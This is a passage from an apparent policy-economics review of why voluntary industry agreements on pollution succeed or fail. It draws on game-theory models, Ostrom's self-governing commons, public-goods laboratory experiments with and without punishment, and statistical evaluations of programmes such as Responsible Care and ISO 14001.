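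A regulator may have good reason to accept a smaller cut in pollution than a law would require. Suppose the law would make a firm cut 10 tonnes, the cost of a cut is the square of the tonnage, and pressing for the law has a 40% chance of success. Pressing for it would then cut 4 tonnes on average, at an average cost to the firm of 40. For 40 the firm could make a certain cut of about 6.3 tonnes, so any certain cut between 4 and 6.3 tonnes is better for both sides. In the model in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), such an agreement always exists when there is only one firm, and the cut is generally larger when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, but this is not guaranteed.

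The firm is willing to pay less as the threat of a law fades. If the chance of a law drops from 40% to 10%, the firm's limit falls from 40 to 10, which buys about 3.2 tonnes. The firm will not tear out filters it has already installed, but it has good reason to stop paying a recurring cost, such as inspectors' wages, once that cost exceeds the new limit. We should therefore expect promises that companies make during a political scare to weaken afterwards, unless they involved spending that companies cannot undo.

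Firms can also weaken the threat of legislation by making some cuts voluntarily. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) treated the chance of a law as fixed. In Fleckinger and Glachant's *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (2010), the regulator decides how hard to push for a law, and it has less to gain by pushing if a firm has already cleaned up a little. Suppose the firm cuts 4 tonnes on its own, at a cost of 16, and this lowers the chance of a law from 40% to 20%. The firm now expects to pay 100 with a probability of 20% and 16 otherwise, which averages 32.8, so it will not agree to spend more than that in total. The largest cut the regulator can obtain therefore falls from 6.3 tonnes to 5.7. Fleckinger and Glachant found that voluntary cuts of this kind reduce social welfare when a negotiated agreement follows and improve it when legislation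 is the regulator's only tool. The cuts make no difference to welfare if the regulator can affect the strictness of the law but not its chance of passing.

Lobbying can also weaken the threat of legislation. If a firm can spend 15 on lobbying to reduce the chance of the same law from 40% to 10%, it expects to pay a total of 25, less than the 35 an agreement would cost. *Non-binding voluntary agreements* (2007) therefore advises governments to use such agreements selectively, depending on the sector and on how much influence lobbyists have in Congress.

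### Keeping campaigners at home

In another group of models, companies try to keep a proposal from reaching the legislature. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), citizens who want a law have to spend time and money organising. If companies clean up enough on their own, the remaining benefit of a law may no longer justify a campaign.

Several scholars cited in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) give the usual advice that voluntary schemes work best under a strong threat. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, found that the relationship is less simple. The table applies their model to the 10-tonne law, for an industry that acts as one firm. A campaign costs the campaigners as much as they would gain from a 1-tonne cut, so they don't campaign if the chance of a law times the extra tonnes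 it would cut is no more than 1.

| Chance that a proposed law passes | Voluntary cut that prevents a campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 tonnes | 0 | 0 | Nothing, and nobody campaigns |
| 15% | 3.3 tonnes | 11 | 15 | Cuts voluntarily |
| 40% | 7.5 tonnes | 56 | 40 | Nothing, and faces a campaign |
| 80% | 8.75 tonnes | 77 | 80 | Cuts voluntarily |

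When a law is unlikely, a small voluntary cut in pollution is enough to discourage campaigners from seeking one. When a law is almost certain, the industry would have to clean up anyway and saves a little by doing so early. In between, cutting pollution enough to prevent a campaign costs the industry more than risking a law. A stronger threat can therefore reduce voluntary effort, and a campaign for a law is most likely when the threat is moderate.

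Companies may also do more when they can't tell how strong their opponents are, cutting emissions enough to discourage even a well-organised group. Lyon and Maxwell offered this as an explanation for the Chicago Climate Exchange, whose 28 large companies promised to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 4% by 2006 even though the Bush administration had rejected mandatory limits.

### Free riding on the effort to avert a law

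The firms in an industry rarely act as one. When they all face the threat of a law, each gains if the others do enough to avert it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. A regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of 4 per unit if the firms don't do this voluntarily. If both firms take part, each cuts 2 units, but if only one does, it has to cut all 4.

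| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 takes part** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If Firm 2 takes part, Firm 1 does better by staying out. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 does better by making the whole cut alone, because it would keep 84, compared with 64 after the tax. So one firm free rides and the industry still meets its target. This is wasteful because one firm makes an expensive 4-unit cut when each firm could make a cheap 2-unit cut. With many firms, Dawson and Segerson again expect only some to take part and the industry to meet its target.

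The result depends on each participating firm knowing that the law will come if it withdraws. Without that certainty, the agreement looks much more fragile. Suppose the law would cost each of ten firms 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. Each firm can spend 30 on cleaning up, which lowers that chance by 4 percentage points. If all ten do so, the law has no chance of passing, and each has paid 30 to avoid an expected loss of 40. But a single firm's spending saves that firm only 4 and saves the other nine 36 between them, so no firm spends anything and the industry is back in a prisoners' dilemma. Segerson and Miceli similarly found that free riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms. The European Environment Agency reported in 1997 that small and medium-sized firms often free rode on agreements their trade associations had signed. The agency thought this might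 do little harm to an agreement's environmental results but could put the agreement itself at risk.

### Groups that police themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that scholars too often assume that only an outside government or private ownership can solve problems in which each party gains by defecting. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes villages that ran shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries under their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed a family to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed over the winter. The official who counted the cows could fine offenders and keep half of the fine. Farmers around Valencia in Spain took water from their canals in turn, so the next farmer in line was there to see whether the previous one took too much.

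Comparing systems that lasted with others that collapsed, Ostrom identified eight conditions that the durable ones shared:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local circumstances, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of those who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
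5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government accepts their right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups within larger ones.

The repeated game helps explain why small penalties can work. In a single round of the race between two companies, an expected fine must exceed 2 points to deter racing. In the repeated game, a fine of just 1 point reduces the temptation payoff from 5 to 4, which lowers the threshold for δ from 0.5 to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or about 0.33. Companies too impatient to keep a promise backed only by the threat of retaliation may therefore keep it when a modest fine is added. Monitoring also helps because it shortens the time a company can cheat before the others respond, but each member would rather let the others pay for it. Törbel addressed this by giving the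 official a share of the fines.

These examples are a serious objection to the second step of the hypothesis, because the villagers had a clear conflict of interest and still kept their agreements for generations. But the villagers used private penalties, so the examples show that a group can enforce its own agreements, not that promises work without enforcement.

Ostrom limited the argument to renewable resources whose users can seriously harm one another but not outsiders, and the largest groups in the study had about 15,000 members. An industry whose pollution harms the public falls outside those limits. A farmer who loses water to a neighbour complains at once, but a factory owner loses nothing when another factory dumps waste in a distant river. Companies have a motive to police each other mainly when one company's accident would damage them all or lead to a law binding them all. They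 may also lack the seventh condition, since competition law can prevent rivals from jointly restricting what they sell and punishing those who refuse. This is consistent with Héritier and Eckert's finding that industry associations have only weak sanctions against free riders.

### Where legislators enter the models

The repeated-game models give good support to the first two steps of the hypothesis if it is limited to the claim that voluntary restraint should fail when the parties are impatient or numerous, when cheating is hard to see, or when the winner takes a decisive prize. They only partly cover the third step, visibility. Rivals do the punishing in these models, so cheating matters only if rivals see it. Engineers at a competing company might recognise a broken promise within weeks, while voters and legislators might learn of it years later or not at all.

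There is much less support for the fourth step, the binding response. Segerson and Miceli assume a probability that legislators will act, and Dawson and Segerson assume that the tax follows automatically if the industry misses its target. In the model with a single firm, an agreement always exists, so if both sides sign it and keep to it, the threat of a law is enough and the law never passes. Campaigns for a law do occur in Lyon and Maxwell's middle range, but there the industry has made no promise that it could break.

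Fleckinger and Glachant come closest to explaining a binding response. In their model, the regulator pushes harder for a law when the firm has done less, because the law would then achieve more. This fits the idea that failure leads to regulation. But the model assumes that the regulator wants only what is best for society and knows exactly how much pollution the firm has cut, and that the chance of legislators approving a given proposal depends only on the regulator's effort. None of the models by itself predicts that legislators will act. The governments in Schäfer's account knew about unemployment and agreed that it was a problem, but still refused to bind themselves.

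## Laboratory experiments with and without enforcement

In a game-theory model, the players work out what pays them best and then do it. Real people may behave differently, and economists test this by paying volunteers to play the same games. They can also have the same people face the same temptation to defect with and without enforcement, a comparison that no government can make with an industry.

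### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game, a prisoners' dilemma for more than two players. In the version used in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter 1999), four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the tokens in the project by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four players, regardless of how much each contributed.

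Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everybody contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes one token gets only 0.4 of it back, so contributing nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do. When three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider ends up with 44 tokens and the others with 24.

People contribute more at first than this reasoning predicts, but their contributions fall over time. Fehr and Gächter cite a review of 12 such experiments, in which players contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens in the early rounds. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to the many people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less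 than the others. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens falls to 1.3 by the tenth round, although nobody in the group is a determined free rider. A voluntary agreement could decay in the same way, even if all the parties meant well when they signed it.

### Adding and removing punishment

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of this game and ten rounds with an extra stage, in which players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's income. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took away 10% of the target's income for that round. Ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of it. Some groups stayed together throughout. In other sessions the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so a player who punished a free rider would almost certainly not benefit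 if that person contributed more later, and a selfish player would never punish anyone.

The players did punish, and contributions rose sharply. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, final round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

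Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed all 20 tokens in the final round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. Players gave the heaviest punishment to those who fell furthest below the others' average contribution. In these groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average lost about two-thirds of their income for the round.

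This is strong evidence for the second step of the hypothesis, because the people and the temptation to defect were the same and only the penalty differed. As in Ostrom's villages, the enforcer did not have to be a government. In the groups that stayed together, cooperation was higher at the end than at the beginning, even though the players knew which round would be the last and, by the usual backward reasoning, cooperation should have collapsed from the start.

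### Choosing to live with penalties

Fehr and Gächter imposed the punishment stage on their players, but in an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose whether to play with sanctions. Gürerk (2007) reports in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* that 84 participants, in seven populations of 12, played 30 rounds. Before each round, they chose between a group with no sanctions and a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

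Only 37% of players chose the group with sanctions in the first round. They contributed more than the others (12.7 tokens out of 20, against 7.3), but they punished so heavily that they earned less, about 38 tokens against 44. Free riders in the other group then had fewer and fewer contributors to exploit. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders outside it. By the last round, 93% of players had chosen sanctions and were contributing 19.4 tokens on average, while the few who stayed outside contributed nothing. In 27% of the moves into the group with sanctions, the player went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Punishment became rarer over time because the threat of it was enough to keep players contributing.

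Gürerk estimates that at least 15% of participants both contributed a lot and paid to punish those who did not. If nobody had been willing to pay for punishment in the early rounds, the group with sanctions would have had little advantage.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. In five of them, as in the original, most players chose sanctions by the end, and those who did contributed and earned more. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions in the last round. In Warsaw players with sanctions contributed 18 tokens on average but did not earn significantly more than those without. They would have earned about 51 tokens a round without penalties but earned about 46, so penalties and the cost of imposing them used up nearly half of the gain from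 cooperating. Between 53% and 69% of players chose sanctions in the first round, so the initial reluctance seen in the original did not reappear.

Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending the result to places with other cultural traditions. One reason is antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who cooperate. Even Fehr and Gächter's students sometimes punished people who had contributed more than average, though much less than they punished free riders. *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite*, on experiments in urban and rural Russia, treats spite as a limit on what groups can achieve by policing themselves. Private punishment works only if it is aimed at free riders, which is one argument for having an inspector enforce set rules instead.

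### What talk can do

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this idea in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, using a game about a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, where each player gains by taking more but leaves less for the rest. Depending on the version, players could talk (once or repeatedly), fine one another, or do both.

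*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) surveys 39 experiments and reports that 56% of groups that could choose whether to have fines adopted them. Those groups reached 89% of the best possible result, or 84% after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them. The groups that rejected fines reached 28%. The fines may not explain the whole gap, since people who vote for penalties may be more cooperative to begin with. Fehr and Gächter point out that these players also stayed with the same people and did not know when the game would end, so even selfish players had reason to cooperate.

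Communication can help groups cooperate even without penalties for defecting. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups had to invest enough money to avoid a shared loss, and they did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication did not sway committed free riders. It seems to have worked by keeping cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind.

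### When the danger has a known edge

Talk works best when everyone knows exactly how much effort will prevent a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each player had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, although the experimenters did not tell the players this. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips.

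Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but the pledges were not binding. In some groups, a computerised wheel picked the threshold at random between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. This uncertainty affects the payoffs, which are given as one player's expected earnings in euros. A fair share is 15 chips if the threshold is known and 20 if it is uncertain, because the group then needs 200 chips to be sure of reaching it.

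| | The other nine contribute their share | The other nine contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Known threshold:** contribute a fair share | 32.50 | 10.75 |
| **Known threshold:** contribute nothing | 22.75 | 16.00 |
| **Uncertain threshold:** contribute a fair share | 30.00 | 6.00 |
| **Uncertain threshold:** contribute nothing | 37.00 | 16.00 |

With a known threshold, a player who expects the others to contribute does best by contributing too, because holding back would cause the disaster. This is a coordination game, in which the players only have to trust one another. With an uncertain threshold, a player does better by contributing nothing, whether or not the others contribute, so the game is a prisoners' dilemma. Each chip above 100 lowers the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it, plus the €0.05 that everyone receives,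 far less than the €1 an expensive chip costs. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten.

The results followed the theory closely. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not the players knew how large it would be. In each of the two failures, a single player contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, and 16 contributed so little that they had no chance of doing so. The groups facing an uncertain threshold had promised slightly more than the others. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups pledged 158 chips on average and contributed 77. When the threshold was known, 98% of players kept their pledges, compared with about a fifth when it was uncertain.

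In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how much uncertainty would ruin a voluntary agreement, then tested the prediction. If the threshold can lie anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip lowers the risk of falling short by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the player. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back, so contributing is worthwhile only if w is no more than 15/0.95, or 15.8. They ran five versions of the experiment with ten groups each. The figures for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of the 2012 experiment and probably come from the same groups.

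| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, but no group escaped when the range was ten chips wider.

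A known threshold acts as an automatic penalty that no party can evade or lobby against. Parties that seem to gain by defecting may therefore keep a voluntary agreement if they can all see the point at which defection would ruin them, and the hypothesis needs an exception for such cases. Few real dangers have such a clear threshold, but even an uncertain one helps somewhat. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), which reviews these experiments, reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing none.

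### Pledge and review

The 2015 Paris climate agreement relies on countries to set their own targets and review one another's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a simple form of this with 195 students in groups of five. A group could contribute up to 100 chips, most of them expensive. If it contributed 50 or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100. The players set a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed in two stages.

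In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), the scale that German schools use, and everyone saw the average grades. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's pay.

In every version the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Grading raised the pledges, and in two of the three versions it raised the targets. It had much less effect on contributions. Grading at the end raised contributions the most, by 19%, and cut the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Grading at the other two points had no significant effect on contributions. Players who saw both pledges and contributions gave worse grades to those who had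 pledged a lot, because many of the high pledgers had not contributed what they pledged.

This experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart to the peer review in the EU's open method of coordination, and it suggests that review changes what parties say more than what they do. But it may understate the effect of review, because each group played for real money only once. A bad grade at the end could not hurt a player later, whereas governments face the same colleagues year after year.

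### Voting for binding rules

Experiments in which a group can vote to bind itself come closest to the fourth step, the binding response. In their survey of experiments, Dannenberg and Gallier found that almost all the rules offered improved cooperation once adopted, but that groups often rejected them at first. The table shows some of the surveyed experiments in which groups could vote repeatedly.

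| Rule on offer | Groups adopting it at the first vote | Groups adopting it by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs that make full cooperation stable, at no cost | About half | 100% |
| The same rule, at a fixed cost | None | About half |
| Power to expel a member, at no cost | 30% | 96% |
| The same power, at a fixed cost | 4% | 52% |
| Payoffs that make cooperation the best choice, but with lower earnings for everyone | 55% | 90% |

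In the first row, every group offered the free rule adopted it at the second vote, after a single round of play. This fits the hypothesis well, since people become more willing to accept compulsion after seeing voluntary cooperation fail. But adoption fell by roughly half when the rule carried a modest cost, even though groups with the costly rule in the first pair cooperated more and earned more than those without it.

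Groups that had to decide once, for ten rounds, whether to allow sanctions often chose badly. In one experiment from the survey, which required a unanimous decision, 62% of groups chose no sanctions and contributed 27% of their tokens, while 13% chose punishment and contributed 81%. Early reluctance to adopt sanctions can therefore become permanent when the decision is hard to revisit.

People are also often unwilling to bind themselves while others stay free. In experiments where a rule applied only to those who joined but everyone enjoyed the benefits, 51% of players joined at the first opportunity and 49% at the last, so experience did not make them more likely to join. In one of these experiments, players often voted down a rule that would have paid off for its members because one person in their group of four had stayed out. When players could set the minimum membership themselves, they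 usually required everyone to join. This preference may help to explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation, since a government can bind the whole industry.

Groups are less likely to adopt a rule when members disagree over who should bear its burden. In an experiment on sharing a common resource, players proposed how much each member could take and then voted on the proposals. Groups adopted a proposal 61% of the time when all members had the same costs, but 32% of the time when some had higher costs. This supports Schäfer's suspicion that a conflict that stops parties from cooperating voluntarily can also stop them from passing a rule.

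One experiment in the survey bears on the third step, visibility. Players could choose between groups with and without punishment, and the experimenters varied how often the contributions they displayed were correct. When the display was always or nearly always correct, more than 80% of players ended up in a group with punishment. When it was correct only half the time, so that players could not tell who had cheated, just over 60% did, and punishment did less to raise contributions and earnings.

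Small fines can raise contributions if the group has voted for them. In one experiment, a fine too low to make cooperation the more profitable choice still raised average contributions from 22% to 64% of players' tokens. In a similar experiment with students and workers in China, contributions rose from 38% to 59%, but earnings did not improve. Cooperation tends to be higher under rules that a group has chosen than under the same rules imposed from outside, perhaps because the vote shows players that others intend to cooperate. But many groups never adopt a rule and then do poorly, so Dannenberg and Gallier do not conclude that groups should be left to choose.

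### What the games leave out

In most of these games, the people who vote on a rule are bound by it and receive all the benefits. Legislators, by contrast, do not run the factories they regulate, and the residents downstream who suffer from the pollution do not own them. Voters may therefore demand rules that the industry would reject. Players also usually see every contribution on a screen within seconds, so the experiments largely take the third step for granted.

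The experiments also leave out lobbying. A player can vote against a fine but cannot hire someone to persuade the others that the fine would put them out of work, and nobody can weaken the rule in a committee after it has passed. The experimenters usually write the rule in advance, and in many experiments a computer collects the fines without error or appeal. Groups that reject a rule can also vote again a few minutes later, while a parliament that rejects a bill may not return to the subject for years.

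Firms also differ from students. A manager who keeps a costly promise spends the shareholders' money and may lose the job for it. But a firm has lawyers, a reputation to protect and a future beyond a two-hour session, which could make it more careful about breaking its word.

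## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in industry

To learn whether voluntary programmes change what companies do, economists have to study existing programmes, which companies chose whether to join. In 2008 Schneiberg and Bartley thought that researchers had barely begun to examine the programmes' effects systematically. Pollution is comparatively well studied, partly because a binding rule has since 1987 required American manufacturers above a certain size to report their releases of more than two hundred toxic chemicals, whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme.

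### Would it have happened anyway?

A programme's effect is the difference between what its members did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the second part, which researchers call the counterfactual. The American chemical industry's toxic emissions, weighted by how dangerous each chemical is, fell by nearly half in the decade after 1987. Researchers could wrongly credit a voluntary programme that began in those years with cuts that new laws and better equipment would have produced anyway.

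Because companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, comparing those that joined with similar companies that stayed out can make the programme look more or less effective than it is. Suppose that some companies already plan to install filters that will cut their pollution by 30%, and they join for the publicity, while the rest cut theirs by 10%. A programme that does nothing will then seem to reduce pollution by 20 percentage points. If the joiners instead run old plants and could manage only a 5% cut on their own, the programme will look harmful even if it helps them reach 8%, because the other companies cut their pollution by 10%. Assigning companies to a programme at random would solve this self-selection problem. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2006) point out in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that evaluation is difficult without such experiments.

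### Responsible Care and pollution

The US chemical industry's trade body started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. Over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member of the association had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices.

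The codes covered procedures, while companies set their own targets and graded their own progress in a yearly report to the association. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by 2000 it had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements, and competition law limited the other penalties it could use.

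King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Programme members were about a tenth of the companies but owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and type of product, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

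Members were larger and better known than other companies, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where yearly changes typically ran to about 0.4, but it was unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate comparison of the years before and after 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure at the companies that had not joined. If so, non-members are a poor guide to what would have happened without the programme, because it changed their conduct too.

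They also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left the programme, which removes the effect of any difference between companies that stays constant over time. The members' disadvantage was then no longer distinguishable from chance. But this comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left, so it could easily miss a real effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed self-selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instruments, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect a given plant's pollution. One set described the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes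 a member too, although the New Jersey cleanup does not itself make that plant cleaner.

In a simplified example, 60% of plants whose sister plants are under pressure belong to members, compared with 20% of other plants, and the first group emits 4 tonnes more per plant on average. If the 40-point gap in membership is the only reason, the estimated effect of membership is 4/0.4, or 10 tonnes more per plant.

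Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant in their sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so joining set a plant back by nearly four years. The result depends on the assumption that companies do not pass cleaner technology from one plant to another. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, they estimated that the effect on air pollution per employee lay between a 2% cut and a 12% increase. The evidence that members did worse than outsiders is therefore uncertain, but neither pair of researchers found any sign that membership reduced pollution on average.

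The earlier version also tested Dawson and Segerson's prediction that some firms would bear the burden while others free-rode. The programme significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of participating plants.

King and Lenox suggest that membership might even do harm. Outsiders who can't tell clean members from dirty ones will give both the benefit of the doubt, so a dirty company can make less effort to clean up once it has joined. They add that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by influencing public opinion instead of cutting emissions, whereas villagers who share a fishery have to protect the fish.

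### Adding outside auditors

Both pairs of researchers pointed to the lack of independent checks. The association announced in 2002 that it would introduce them, made certification by outside auditors mandatory from 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete the audits. By 2002, according to an early draft by Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations already covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988.

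The new certification rule let researchers test the value of auditing. They subtracted the change in non-members' emissions from the change in members' emissions over the same years. If members cut 15 tonnes after the rule and non-members cut 12, the estimated effect of the rule is a cut of 3 tonnes. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

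This may be because the auditors certified that a company had a management system for setting goals and reviewing progress. The standard required no particular level of emissions, so a company with a well-documented plan to do very little could presumably pass.

### Where members had their own reasons to act

Responsible Care seems to have worked much better against accidents, even before the association brought in auditors. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, again using instruments to deal with self-selection. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents, or about 15% if the underlying accident rate was the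 same. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

The most likely reason is that accidents and routine emissions harm different people. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, while much of the harm from everyday emissions falls on the neighbours. A manager who hears at an association workshop how a competitor prevents explosions has good reason to copy the method even if nobody checks.

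ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, may be another programme that worked. Companies choose whether to seek certification, which independent auditors grant. Michael Toffel, in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, studied thousands of American manufacturing plants and found that the standard attracted companies with better environmental records, which improved further after adopting it. Later results are less consistent. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, found that the effect varied between countries and types of environmental impact, and warned that the usual instruments may not fully remove self-selection. In Sweden, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016) compared the rate of improvement at certified and uncertified firms in six areas and found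 no significant difference in any.

The chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001, so the two programmes used similar audits, but only ISO 14001 certification accompanied improvement. Companies that apply for ISO 14001 certification may already intend to improve, whereas the chemical association required certification of every member, including those that had joined for its lobbying. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

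### Typical effects across programmes

Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited a 2007 book on seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, each of which specialists compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The table draws on their summary in Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*

| Programme | What encouraged participants | Estimated effect |
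|---|---|---|
| 33/50, United States (toxic chemicals) | Good publicity, fear of regulation | Up to 28%, but disputed |
| Energy agreements, Denmark | Near-total rebate on green taxes, repayable on failure | 2% to 8% |
| Climate change agreements, United Kingdom | Part of a package with an energy tax and emissions trading | Modest |
| Keidanren plan, Japan (greenhouse gases) | Threat of a tax or mandatory limits | Under 10%, and hard to separate from an economic slowdown |
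| Industry declaration, Germany (cement) | No incentive or threat at first | About none |
| Climate Wise, United States (greenhouse gases) | Technical advice | Little or none, and undetectable after two years |
| Household energy saving, California | Expert advice | Several per cent in at least two of three schemes |

Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, estimate that the typical reduction is probably no more than 5%. They consider this worth having where a law would be slow or politically impossible, but they found no solid evidence that voluntary action can produce fundamental improvements.

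German industry's 1995 declaration shows that a promise can be misleading without a baseline. The industry promised to reduce its fuel consumption by up to 20% by 2005, and by 2000 it had fulfilled most of its commitments. Only cement makers had records going back far enough for a proper comparison, and their fuel efficiency had improved each year at about the same rate as in the previous two decades. The OECD explains in a policy checklist that companies know better than governments how their pollution is likely to develop, so they can agree to targets they would have reached anyway. Its earlier assessment, *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003), concluded that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches is "often questionable" and their economic efficiency generally low.

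The largest estimate in the table, for the 33/50 programme, is the most contested. The Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by half by 1995, and releases fell by much more than the target. But an ozone treaty and a new clean air law also restricted some of these chemicals. Several studies found that the programme contributed to the fall, while one that left out two chemicals covered by the treaty found that participation led to higher emissions. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found no association between participation and the decline.

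Stronger incentives made little difference to how much each participant did. Every energy programme reduced emissions by less than 10%, whether it offered a tax rebate or only advice. Incentives had more effect on how many companies joined. A 5% cut by companies responsible for 90% of an industry's emissions lowers the total by 4.5%, but the same cut by companies responsible for 20% lowers it by only 1%.

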